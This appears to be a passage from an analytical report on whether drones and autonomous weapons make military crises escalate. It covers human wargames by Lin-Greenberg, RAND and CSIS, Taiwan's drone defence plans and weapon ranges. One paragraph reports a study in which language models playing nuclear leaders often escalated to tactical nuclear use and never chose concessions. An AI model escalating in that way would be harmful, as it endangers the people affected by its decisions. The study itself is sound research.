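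Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven games are too few for ordinary statistics, but they allow a rough calculation. Only the three teams that had lost a crew chose strikes. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance of this split would be one in 35, or about 3 percent. The type of aircraft therefore probably did matter, but how much is far less certain. Even if half of all teams would order strikes after losing a drone, there would be about a 6 percent chance that all four teams that lost one would decline.

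### What the 2025 book adds

*The Remote Revolution* combines these experiments with historical cases and archival research. Its main idea is that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", a phrase quoted in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. The ladder represents the steps between a diplomatic protest and all-out war. A state that wants to do more than protest without risking a pilot can now send a drone, and its rival can shoot the drone down without killing anyone. According to the publisher's description, Lin-Greenberg also thinks a drone attack is less likely than one by a crewed aircraft to affront the honour of the state it hits, which gives that state another reason for restraint.

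Lin-Greenberg's most vivid example is the American U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960, capturing its pilot, Gary Powers. A summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed as a result. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the plane had been a drone, because Moscow would have been embarrassed to admit the intrusion and Washington would have ignored the loss. The Cold War drone losses support his claim about Washington. His claim about Moscow is weaker, since rivals did put captured American drones on display, and Khrushchev could have done the same if he had wanted a quarrel.

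Lin-Greenberg is more cautious in the book than his publisher, which claims that his findings "prove conclusively" that drones are less destabilising than people say. He writes that "the remote revolution does not suggest that drones prevent war" and calls the trends probabilistic. He also leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous.

### Readier to send, readier to shoot

The low stakes of losing a drone affect both sides' choices before any shootdown. Lin-Greenberg cites research showing that American presidents, security officials and the public are more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. A rival government that expects no retaliation for destroying a drone can do so to show displeasure, impress its own public or learn about the other side's technology. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more prone to shoot down a rival's drone for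 this reason.

The incidents show the same preference for acting against drones rather than crewed craft. China took the glider and left the Bowditch alone, and Iran says it spared the patrol plane. In September 2025 NATO pilots fired at Russian drones over Poland. When three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace the same month, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down, according to MIT News, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat. Russian forces sent both the drones and the fighters, so doubt about whom NATO was dealing with is unlikely to explain the difference. The risk that the drones would explode on a Polish town could be part of the reason.

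Whether drones make crises safer overall depends on how these effects balance. Suppose a rival shoots down two crewed aircraft in ten years and each loss has a 20 percent chance of leading to strikes. That gives an average of 0.4 rounds of strikes over the decade. If the owner sends drones instead and each loss has a 2 percent chance, the average reaches 0.4 at 20 losses, and further losses make strikes more likely than they were with crewed aircraft. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The wargames are too few to show them, since four refusals are consistent with anything from almost no risk to nearly an even chance.

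*Remote Controlled Restraint* predicts that drones will bring more military confrontations during crises but that these confrontations are unlikely to escalate. This is plausible for isolated reconnaissance flights but harder to rely on once a crisis is under way and leaders are watching for signs of an attack. Shooting down a surveillance drone is a low-risk way to protest in calm periods, but during a crisis it is also what a state would do to blind its rival before striking. The drone's owner has also lost the sensor that might have helped it distinguish a protest from preparation for an attack.

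### Whether machines make war itself look cheap

A government that finds it easy to send a drone may still be reluctant to start a war. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND School doctoral dissertation, models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It suggests that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain. In a survey about a hypothetical Russian military intervention, the use of robotic weapons did not significantly change Russian public support, and moral arguments had the most influence.

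In the bargaining example from the discussion of preemptive war, war cost each side 15, and any split between 35–65 and 65–35 kept the peace. If drones cut that cost to 10, only splits between 40–60 and 60–40 keep the peace. With a first-strike advantage of ten percentage points as well, each state expects 60 minus 10, or 50, from attacking first, so only an even split keeps the peace. With the same advantage at the old cost, any split between 45–55 and 55–45 would. A lower cost of war and an incentive to strike first are therefore more dangerous together than either is alone.

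In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak write that AI could make aggression look easier, for example by lowering its human and material costs. They conclude that such effects are unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight reduce the risk further.

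Nuclear deterrence is the strongest of these reasons, and it can be included in the same calculation. If a war carries a 1 percent chance of a nuclear exchange, and each state counts that exchange as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from fighting rises by 10, twice the amount by which the drones reduced it. But deterrence works only to the extent that leaders believe the war could turn nuclear. Uncrewed weapons may lead them to think it will not, because a fight between machines looks easy to stop, and leaders are most likely to misjudge the losses from a clash they expect to keep small.

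Leaders deciding whether to start a war may also be wrong about who will have to fight. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) recalls that the American general Matthew Ridgway warned in the 1950s against relying on air and naval forces to achieve military aims. A method chosen because it is cheap can create a situation on the ground that only large numbers of soldiers can repair. This danger can arise if the war merely looks cheap to those leaders.

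### Where restraint might fail

All the players in Lin-Greenberg's games were on the American side, and none had to answer to voters. He suggests running the games with civilian officials and people from other countries. Russia's silence over its drone in 2015 is some evidence that such restraint is not unique to Americans. No comparable experiment has tested Chinese officers, whose reactions would matter most around Taiwan. Lin-Greenberg's teams also responded to a written script rather than a live opponent, so the games did not reveal how Katunia would have interpreted a show of force or a fighter escort.

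The lost drone was easy to give up. A Predator cost a little over $4 million, against $17 million for the MC-12, and one participant joked that Katunia was helping to retire an old model. Another said that for an "extremely sensitive aircraft" the United States could send special forces or carry out a strike. The RQ-4 cost about thirty times as much as a Predator, and after Iran destroyed it the president came close to ordering an attack that would have killed people. His decision to stop is good evidence of restraint, but how close he came is good evidence that restraint has a limit.

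The number of drones lost would probably affect the response more than their price. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks could bring a stronger response, especially if the losses reduced a state's ability to operate, and that a state with a small fleet would reach this point sooner. A forward-deployed force of 500 strike drones can still do its job after losing one, but if it loses 300 in a night, its owner has lost much of what it was counting on to stop an invasion and has to consider that the invasion may be next. The owner would then have as strong a practical reason to retaliate as it would for crewed forces, a reason the teams lacked when they lost a single Predator.

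Drones carry no crew, but in a depot on an ally's island they have mechanics, guards and operators around them, and perhaps a town nearby. A rival that attacked them before launch, when they are most vulnerable, would kill some of these people. The restraint that follows the loss of a lone drone over the sea would be unlikely to follow such an attack, and an attacker who counted on it could make a serious mistake.

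The evidence is thinnest on autonomy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016) says the glider seized in 2016 had just finished a pre-programmed route, and the Russian drones over Poland were probably following set routes too. Remote pilots flew the Reaper and the Predators of the experiment. None of these machines could return fire on its own. In one of the drone games, a player asked whether to "escalate to deter", and an Army officer answered that they did not want to start a war. The restraint that Lin-Greenberg measured came from half an hour of such discussion. A drone that returns fire by itself may kill the attacking pilot before its owner has decided that losing a machine is not worth a fight.

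## Two wargames on AI-enabled forces, by RAND and CSIS

Nobody has observed two great powers manage a crisis with large numbers of autonomous weapons on both sides, so researchers have simulated such crises in games with human players. In Lin-Greenberg's experiment, the lost drone was remotely piloted and the players made every decision themselves. Two American think tanks, RAND and CSIS, added artificial intelligence to their games. In RAND's game, published in 2020, both sides used weapons and planning software that could act on their own, and a blockade escalated into a missile attack on a fleet. In CSIS's 2023 games, players knew either a lot or very little about a rival's AI, and this had no clear effect on how they handled the early crisis.

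### RAND's conflict with China

RAND described its game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues. They set it in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all have autonomous weapons in large numbers. Much of the action takes place around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, published a move-by-move account in December 2020:

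| Step | Move | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | China declared that it would impose its will on the region. | An American cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for advising commanders. The carrier was not modern enough for this to matter much. |
| 2 | Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the islands, with their ships' missile defences in fully autonomous mode. | China watched. |
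| 3 | On its AI's direction, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. | The Americans saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed. |
| 4 | China began unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. | Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces. |
| 5 | China shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. | Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. |
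| 6 | China fired a full-scale missile salvo at the fleets around the islands. | The fleets suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. |

The American side said that if the game had continued, it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

Steps 4 and 5 fit the definition of inadvertent escalation. China attacked the ship and the aircraft deliberately, but because neither had a crew, the attacks may have looked like a low-risk way to apply pressure. Japan and the United States eventually found them unacceptable and hit back at a crewed target, and the resulting deaths gave China a reason to retaliate.

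RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The sequence above does not show this very clearly, because a blockade and a submarine campaign normally unfold over days or weeks, which leaves governments time to talk. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation instead attributes the escalation to China's AI making moves that the Americans could not interpret, and to both sides finding it easy to attack machines. Speed could still have made these problems worse, because a faster opponent gives a government less time to work out why a single destroyer has appeared off a port before it has to judge the next move.

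Burgess Laird, one of the report's contributors, warned in a separate RAND commentary, *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), that once fighting moves faster than political decisions, leaders lose the time they need to exchange messages and look for a way out. He also worried about misread signals. If a commander eased off to make room for negotiations, an autonomous weapon programmed to exploit every opening might attack harder. It might also treat a move meant to show resolve only as preparation for an attack.

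The problem with pauses is probably harder to fix. A programmer can describe an incoming missile fairly precisely, but a pause is an absence of attacks, and an enemy who is reloading also stops attacking. People tell the two apart using information from outside the battle, such as a message from an ambassador or a speech by the rival's leader. A weapon would need that information, or an order from someone who had it, and neither would reach a weapon that had lost its radio link.

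### Who decides and who is exposed

RAND classified forces by whether people or machines make most of the decisions and whether people or machines make up most of the force on the battlefield. It judged escalation least likely, and mistakes least harmful, when people make most of the decisions and machines make up most of the force. It judged forces with mostly mach­ine decisions and mostly people on the battlefield the most dangerous, because software makes decisions that people cannot check in time, and people die as a result.

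According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Japan and the United States mostly followed the safer pattern and China the more dangerous one. The safer pattern left Japan and the United States reacting for much of the game, while China chose when to escalate.

The sorting seems to favour stationing remotely controlled drones rather than crewed ships near a rival. But while a state that replaces its crews with drones protects its own people and may respond more calmly to losses, the rival's crews are still at risk. When Japan and the United States finally retaliated in the game, they hit a crewed submarine, which ended the calm that had come from losing only machines.

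RAND found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest this is because a state that shoots down a drone can expect a milder response than one that kills a crew. In the RAND game, China attacked machines before it attacked people. RAND also found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. The two findings are compatible because Japan could be confident that the United States would fight for it while China was confident that the United States would not go to war over one patrol drone.

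For a force on an ally's island, the people on the base who look after the drones may do more to deter a first strike than the drones do, because an attack on the depot would kill some of those people.

### Autonomy settings as signals

Players in the RAND game also changed their weapons' level of autonomy to show resolve and commitment. Japan and the United States did something like this in step 2, when they put their ships' missile defences in fully autonomous mode during the exercise. This follows Schelling's idea that a threat is more believable when the side making it can no longer back down.

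China only observed the exercise. Such a signal might fail because a rival can't see that a system is in automatic mode. The owner has to announce it, and a government that was bluffing could make the same announcement. A missile defence system in automatic mode also threatens only what comes towards it, so a rival that had no plan to approach loses nothing by ignoring the signal.

Automatic mode can cause an accident whether or not the rival has noticed the signal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it carries a 1 percent chance each day of a mistaken shot. A ship that stays in that mode for a 30-day crisis then has a 26 percent chance of at least one. Even a small daily risk adds up when a government wants to look determined for weeks. Lowering the setting would be no easier to prove than raising it, so a government that used autonomy to show resolve could not easily show restraint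 by reducing it.

A government can also make its choices more visible by, for example, warning civilian aircraft away from the area or publishing the rules its weapons follow. Such rules may be worth having even if the rival ignores them. Breaking Defense reported that experts at a CNAS and Hoover Institution wargame reached the same conclusion about safety protocols for uncrewed craft.

### The CSIS experiment

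CSIS designed its games to test predictions of "flash wars" and other AI dangers, whereas RAND had explored a possible future. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2024) argues that these predictions rested on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames, and that nobody had properly tested them.

In early 2023, CSIS researchers recruited 29 people, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, for two tabletop exercises. Every player advised Green State, a nuclear power with a treaty ally called Orange State. Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple State, which also had nuclear weapons. Green and Purple each had a second-strike force, so neither could hope to disarm the other. The researchers used invented countries to keep players from relying on their opinions of China or Russia.

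The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same briefing on the crisis, the military balance and Green's goals. Only the intelligence estimate differed. One group knew how Purple's AI compared with Green's, and the other knew that Purple had AI but not how capable it was or how Purple used it. The players didn't know that CSIS had scripted Purple's moves so that the violence would rise whatever they did.

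1. In the first round, a crisis began over the dispute. Each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, divided equally among diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures and graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were.
2. In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base. Orange intercepted half of them, but the other 20 killed as many as 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers. Players now had to choose a military response and say which part of Purple's battle network it should hit. A battle network is the chain of sensors, communications, data processing, decision systems and weapons that an army uses to find and strike targets.
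3. In the third round, Purple attacked across the whole region with conventional weapons. It hit Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, and destroyed a tenth of Green's air and naval forces. It also threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck back.

The two groups compared as follows:

| | Players who knew Purple's AI capability | Players who did not | Statistically significant difference? |
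| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1, average level of escalation | Similar | Similar | No |
| Round 1, responses at level 1 | 10 | 4 | Not reported separately |
| Round 1, responses at level 3 | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) | Not reported separately |
| Round 2, preferred target | Decision and processing systems | Weapons | No |
| Round 3, military response | Limited strikes | Heavier strikes, still below the nuclear level | Yes |
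| Rounds 2 and 3, expected risk of nuclear escalation | Similar | Similar | No |

In the first round, players in both groups looked for ways to slow the crisis down, and none relied on only one type of measure, such as military action. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region, even though some players feared that Purple's warning software would classify this as preparation for an attack. The players who knew Purple's capability thought this mistake unlikely. They reasoned that wars are rare and extra surveillance is common, so software trained on past events would probably classify the surveillance as harmless.

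That reasoning is sound for software that only estimates probabilities, but it is less useful for predicting what a government will do with the estimate. Schelling's frightened government demands less evidence before acting, so it could set its system to respond to a fairly low probability of war. Its officials might also raise the starting estimate because a crisis was already under way.

Although the first-round averages were similar, players who knew Purple's capability were more likely to choose very mild signals, because they expected Purple's systems to notice them. The other players chose more medium-strength responses, partly to test what Purple could do. Judging from the percentages, each group made only about 39 choices. If every choice were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one at level 3 roughly one time in 20. That figure probably understates the role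 of chance, because each player made three choices and CSIS could have drawn attention to any of six levels.

### What players chose to hit

By the second round, players who knew of Purple's AI capability were drawn to targeting its decision systems. They hoped that spoofing or confusing this software would slow Purple down, limit its ability to retaliate at machine speed and give people on both sides time to think. The processing layer was also among their preferred targets, but they were more careful about attacking it. Large data centres often stand close to power and telecommunications equipment that civilians need, so Purple might take an attack on them as an attack on its population.

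Players who did not know how Purple used AI preferred to hit its weapons. Destroying launchers would reduce Purple's ability to retaliate however good its software was, and a visible strike on a military target would show resolve. Some also worried about cutting Purple's communications, because its software would then keep giving advice based on old data.

CSIS warns against blinding a nuclear rival in particular, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system, Perimeter. One of Perimeter's conditions for retaliation was lost contact with the General Staff, which an attack on communications could cause even if it was meant only to win a conventional battle. Perimeter had other conditions, so a communications failure alone could not have triggered it, but another system might have fewer safeguards.

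Blinding a rival is dangerous even without such a system. In the earlier example of false alarms, a second independent sensor made a mistaken war far less likely. If an attacker destroys one of the two sensors, the rival must either act on a single alarm or wait, with no way to check it. Because its radars were already under fire, the rival would probably also think a nuclear attack more likely, and so would be readier to believe the alarm.

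Laird illustrates the problem with an imagined war around 2030, in which NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, to help drive out an invasion force. NATO would see this as part of an ordinary conventional campaign. But Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same kinds of radars and command networks, so its leaders could fear that NATO meant to destroy those forces next and consider using nuclear weapons while they still could. Uncrewed weapons stationed near a rival's coast are an obvious tool for this kind of attack, so the rival has reason to fear for its nuclear forces even if the weapons' owner plans only to sink ships.

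CSIS suggests that arms control should focus more on limiting which parts of a rival's network a state may attack, and less on counting weapons. Compliance with such limits would be easier to monitor than the settings inside a drone, because a strike on an early-warning radar is hard to hide. But the limits would have to hold during a war, when each side has the most to gain by breaking them.

In the third round, the players who knew Purple's capability chose limited strikes that left a way out. The others, trying to make up for what they did not know, wanted to "escalate to de-escalate", or hit hard enough to persuade the rival to stop. This supports more openness about military AI, at least in general terms.

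### Why the results differ

The games differ in what they varied between sides or groups. In the RAND game, the two sides used different mixes of human and machine control, and their moves shaped the rest of the scenario. In the CSIS games, AI appeared only as information in a briefing, and Purple followed a script. The CSIS games could therefore show how people respond to an escalating rival, but not whether autonomous forces would cause the escalation.

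RAND, by contrast, did not run a comparison game in which the same players blockaded Japan with crewed ships and human planners. A crewed cargo ship might have provoked a stronger response than the uncrewed one did, and the war might have started sooner. The game shows one way that autonomy could contribute to escalation, but not how likely that is.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that a game played only once or twice is still useful for learning how players decide, as well as what they decide. In RAND's game, players used autonomy settings to send messages, and a move recommended by China's AI baffled the American players. A menu of 24 prepared responses makes choices easier to compare, but it leaves less room for surprises like these.

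The lack of a significant difference in the first CSIS round is weak evidence that AI is harmless. If CSIS divided its 29 players evenly, each group had 14 or 15. Suppose 30 percent of the players who knew Purple's capability would choose an aggressive response. A standard test would detect a difference four times out of five only if about 80 percent of the other group would do so. If the other group's share were 54 percent, which would still be a serious effect in a real crisis, the test would miss it about three times out of four. The players also talked to one another in their rooms, so one persuasive player could have swayed several others, and their responses provide less independent evidence than 29 separate decisions would.

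The games can therefore rule out a very large effect of uncertainty about a rival's AI on early decisions, at least for people like these players, but not a moderate one. The significant difference in the third round could be a false positive. CSIS reported six main comparisons, and if each had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 26 percent.

The CSIS game did not test whether AI is inherently escalatory, though CSIS treats the first-round result as evidence against that view. Both groups faced a rival that had AI, so the game compared players who knew about the AI with players who did not. Testing the broader claim would require a third group whose rival had no AI. CSIS lists this among the improvements it would like to see, along with more players from outside the United States.

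### Language models playing the leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, replaced the human players with language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from it. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that made them more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew. The models often forecast their opponents well but could fail badly near a deadline. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike but predicted another threat anyway. GPT-5.2 chose only a final warning, which an accident turned into an all-out nuclear attack. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games,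 and no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. This supports RAND's concern that machines may misread signals, since a model could identify a danger correctly and still fail to act on it. It is not evidence about weapons in the field, because the models played politicians from written descriptions, while a drone's software classifies sensor readings and follows rules about when to fire. The simulation also rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more severe action usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and leaves open whether newer models will behave the same way.

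## Uncrewed forces around Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory and says it may take the island by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has long declined to say whether it would fight for it. About 170 km of water separates the island from the mainland, and all three governments are buying uncrewed weapons that they could use there. The players in the wargames could assume that such forces already existed, but many of those around Taiwan are still only planned.

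### The hellscape concept

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in June 2024 that he intended "to turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Masses of drones would delay the Chinese fleet to give other forces time to arrive. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell 2026) credits Paparo with coining the term. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton 2026), a US Naval War College study of Chinese reactions, dates Indo-Pacific Command's first use of it to August 2023.

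Pettyjohn and Campbell, who work at CNAS, think the idea suits Taiwan better than the United States. Unless American troops were on the island, they would need longer-range drones, which cost more, so they would have fewer of them. The CNAS version for Taiwan has four layers:

| Distance from Taiwan's shore | What the Chinese fleet is doing | What Taiwan would use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 to 40 km | Crossing in formation under air cover | Long-range attack drones, drone boats, cruise missiles |
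| 40 to 5 km | Stopping to launch landing craft | Mines laid by drones, salvos of 15 to 20 attack drones |
| Last 5 km | Running for shore, about 20 craft at a time, for some ten minutes | Small drones and rockets aimed by sight |
| The beach | Unloading | Small drones, mines, anti-tank missiles |

Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that a raid by 100 one-way attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about ten ships. The drones alone would hit two or three. China has more than 140 major surface warships, so Taiwan would need 14 of the combined raids to damage that many. Fewer might be enough. One estimate is that China's navy can land only 19,000 troops in one trip, so its landing ships would have to cross repeatedly, and a ship that needed several days of repairs would miss some of those crossings.

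Taiwan has not adopted this plan. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, it currently envisions using drones mostly for surveillance and short-range attacks on troops and vehicles.

### What is in service and what is only planned

The best-known American programme is Replicator, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023 to field thousands of systems cheap enough to lose. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a February 2025 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, names some of the purchases, including the Switchblade 600 and Altius-600 loitering munitions (small drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it) and the C-100, a quadcopter with a range of just over 10 km. The Pentagon kept other purchases secret. A week before the change of administration in January 2025, Robertson (2025) reported doubts about the programme in *The Pentagon's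 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*.

The Pentagon has since bought drones through other offices, and the largest deliveries it has described went to the Middle East. Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Pentagon said it had sent American forces there more than 25,000 uncrewed and counter-drone systems that year. The total includes equipment for shooting down drones, so it does not show how many can attack. The first American squadron of one-way attack drones also went to the Middle East, in December 2025.

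Less is publicly known about uncrewed forces in the Pacific. During an exercise in the Philippines in May 2026, American forces used one-way attack drones against targets representing Chinese amphibious vehicles (Lariosa 2026, *Taiwanese Forces Deploy American-made Attack Drones Against Maritime Targets*). In October the US Navy deployed an uncrewed vessel with a carrier strike group for the first time (Vincent 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*). It is not publicly clear whether the United States keeps a standing stock of attack drones on the islands near Taiwan.

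Several other American projects exist mainly on paper:

- The Army wants up to 100 uncrewed boats to make up for a shortage of watercraft in the Pacific (Seck (2026), in *Army wants up to 100 drone boats to fill watercraft gap*).
- The Pentagon has asked companies for drone boats that can launch attack drones, ready to test within 120 days (Peck (2026), in *Pentagon puts out call for robot boats that launch attack drones*).
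- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the new Autonomous Warfare Command to start work by 1 October 2027, for which the Pentagon needs legislation from Congress (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Taiwan is the clearest case of a fielded force. Its army has received about 2,000 Altius-600s, Lariosa reported, far more than the 291 that Washington had cleared for sale in 2024, according to FlightGlobal. In June 2026 the army fired them at targets at sea for the first time, using at least three towed launchers with four drones each. Taiwan's own industry is small. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that it produces 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, against a government target of 180,000 a year by 2028.

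Funding is part of the problem. In May 2026 Taiwan's opposition-dominated parliament approved two-thirds of an extra defence budget but reserved the money for American arms. The government then proposed a separate package of T$210 billion (about $6.6 billion) for surveillance drones, coastal attack drones and small drone boats through 2031 (Blanchard 2026, *Taiwan needs a 'hornet's nest' of drones to deter conflict*). The main opposition party offered its own plan with an annual spending cap.

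China has many conventional drones. In Keller (2024), in *The Pentagon Is Planning a Drone 'Hellscape' to Defend Taiwan*, Pettyjohn says that it has built cheaper versions of the large American surveillance and strike drones, and that its many smaller drones may be more worrying because they can take off from the mainland. Evidence for its more advanced systems is weaker:

- **Swarms.** The analysts John Chen and Emilie Stewart found no public evidence that Chinese swarm prototypes had reached full operational status in regular units, The Washington Times (2025) reported.
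- **Drone carriers.** The Diplomat's *The Drone Swarm Paradox in the Taiwan Strait* (2025) expected the Jiu Tian, a jet-powered drone that carries smaller ones, to begin operations in June 2025. A planned start date does not show that a combat unit now flies it.
- **Island networks.** Chinese specialists have proposed defending disputed islands in the South China Sea with linked air, surface and underwater drones, according to Синявская (2026), in *Война роботов*, an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. This is a proposal too.

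People choose the target, or at least the target area, for most of the attack drones now in service. The Belfer Center counts the Switchblade as semi-autonomous because an operator programs its target and can call off the attack while the radio link works. The Altius is harder to classify because its strike version can identify and hit targets such as armoured vehicles by itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the American definition if its owner used it that way. In Taiwan's June drill, soldiers rehearsed detecting and identifying the threat themselves.

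### What each weapon could do to ships in port

Jervis's most useful test of whether a weapon is offensive was its reach. Around Taiwan, the sharpest form of that test is whether the weapon could hit China's invasion fleet before it sails. The figures for the small drone, the long-range drone and the boat describe the capabilities that Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend.

| Weapon | Status | Range | Payload | Against mainland ports, from Taiwan's main island |
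| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small drone steered through its camera | Proposed for beach defence | About 5 km | Small anti-tank or anti-personnel charge | Cannot reach them |
| Altius-600 loitering munition | In service in Taiwan | 160 km | 4 kg | Reaches only the nearest coast and could damage a radar or a parked truck |
| Long-range one-way attack drone | Proposed for Taiwan | At least 300 km | 50 to 100 kg | Reaches ports and airfields and could disable a ship, but would probably not sink it |
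| Attack boat | Proposed for Taiwan | 750 km | 180 kg | Reaches harbours along the coast and might sink a large warship |
| Large surveillance drone | In service with the United States and China | Often thousands of km | Cameras and radar | Can see ships loading and guide other weapons to them |

The small beach-defence drone and the Altius look defensive, unlike the attack boat and the long-range drone. But whether even those two look defensive depends on where Taiwan puts them. Taiwan holds Kinmen, an island less than 4 km from the mainland at its nearest point, and even the small drone could hit the Chinese coast from there.

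An attack boat needs a range of only about 80 km to reach the outer layer from a nearby beach. Pettyjohn and Campbell want 750 km so that boats can leave from Taiwan's east coast, attack from several directions and be harder to find. They want 300 km for the drones for much the same reason, so that crews can launch from many parts of the island. The extra range protects the launchers from a first strike but also puts Chinese harbours within reach, so a designer can't easily make such a weapon both safer from attack and more defensive in appearance.

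Ships in port are also easier to hit than ships at sea. A drone attacking a moving fleet has to find it, tell ships from decoys and get through jamming, whereas a moored ship has a known position. About half of the major vessels Russia lost to Ukraine's naval campaign were hit by cruise missiles in port, The Diplomat notes. Taiwan and the United States would therefore have a military reason to strike while China was still loading its ships, and Chinese commanders would know it.

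The Belfer Center thinks an American president would be unlikely to approve such a strike unless an invasion looked imminent and unavoidable. That is a real restraint, but an invasion might look that way in a crisis if China were loading troops.

Surveillance drones can calm a crisis by showing that the ports are quiet, which helps a government dismiss a false alarm, but they can also make it worse because they supply the coordinates for an attack.

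### How each side describes the weapons

According to Easton's summary of the Chinese sources, a defence ministry spokesman said that Americans promoting the hellscape idea "should prepare to burn in hell". China's main military news outlet called the United States a "paper tiger" and predicted that Taiwan's defenders would all be dead before American help arrived.

Many Chinese military experts take the idea more seriously and see large numbers of cheap drones as one of the keys to future war. Some also think Washington wants to wear down China's will to use force and push it into expensive countermeasures. They have suggested responding with better electronic warfare and intelligence, lasers on ships, and attacks on American supply lines. Easton concludes that the authorities find the concept unsettling but probably doubt that the United States has made it work.

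The concerns that Easton describes are mainly about an invasion failing, and do not include a fear that American drones will attack China without warning, as Soviet planners feared the Pershing II might. This fits the account that Taiwan and the United States give. Raymond Greene, Washington's top diplomat in Taiwan, said in July 2026 that nothing would deter conflict better than making the island "a hornet's nest of air, surface, and subsurface drones" (Blanchard). Drones can sink ships, but Taiwan has no army that could follow them ashore and hold mainland territory, which is a strong point in favour of the argument that such weapons can only stop an invasion.

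Showing that a weapon is defensive reassures only a rival that is content with the status quo. China wants to change Taiwan's status, so even a force that can only defeat an invasion takes away Beijing's ability to invade, which it wants to keep.

Taiwan's growing drone force could give China a reason to attack early even if China fears no attack itself. An article in The Diplomat argues that the build-up tempts Beijing to act before it is complete. It predicted that Taiwan's drones would approach peak effectiveness around 2025 or 2026. China had not invaded by late 2026, but this is weak evidence against the argument because Taiwan's build-up was also slower than planned. The temptation depends on how much harder an invasion would be next year than this year. A jump from 10,000 to 180,000 drones a year would give Beijing much more reason to hurry than a slow increase would.

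*Drones unlikely to offer Taiwan asymmetric edge over China* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reported a third view, from an Australian security expert, that the drones are unlikely to change the military balance fundamentally. If Chinese leaders agree, they need not worry that their chance to attack is shrinking, but the drones also deter them less.

### Why distance pushes the United States to station drones early

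Cheap drones have short ranges because they are small. The Belfer Center gives the example of a 20 kg drone with six rotors. Its 6 kg battery stores 250 watt-hours per kilogram, or 1,500 watt-hours in total. The drone uses 3,000 watts, so it can fly for half an hour and cover 25 km at 50 km/h. To fly 170 km, the width of the Taiwan Strait, it would need about 41 kg of the same batteries, twice its total weight.

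Fixed-wing drones with engines go much farther, but each is larger and more expensive. The United States can therefore buy a few long-range drones or bring many short-range ones close to Taiwan. If it waited until a crisis started, a ship carrying the short-range drones from Hawaii at 20 knots would need about nine days. The Belfer Center assumes that American intelligence would give enough warning of a Chinese attack, and says that otherwise the United States would struggle to get its drones into the region. It concludes that the drones must already be there.

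The nearest places are the islands of Japan and the Philippines. Japan's Yonaguni is about 110 km from Taiwan and a little over 300 km from the nearest part of the Chinese mainland. From there, a drone with a 300 km range could reach ships in the northern strait but not a mainland port. This is a rare case where geography could make a forward deployment look defensive. But China would have to believe the stated range, and Soviet planners did not believe the official range of the Pershing II.

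Such a stock could also attract a first strike. The Belfer Center estimates that China has about 1,000 medium-range ballistic missiles, probably meant for targets beyond Taiwan. The drones would be most valuable in the first days of an invasion, before heavier American forces arrived, so China would gain most by destroying them before its fleet sailed.

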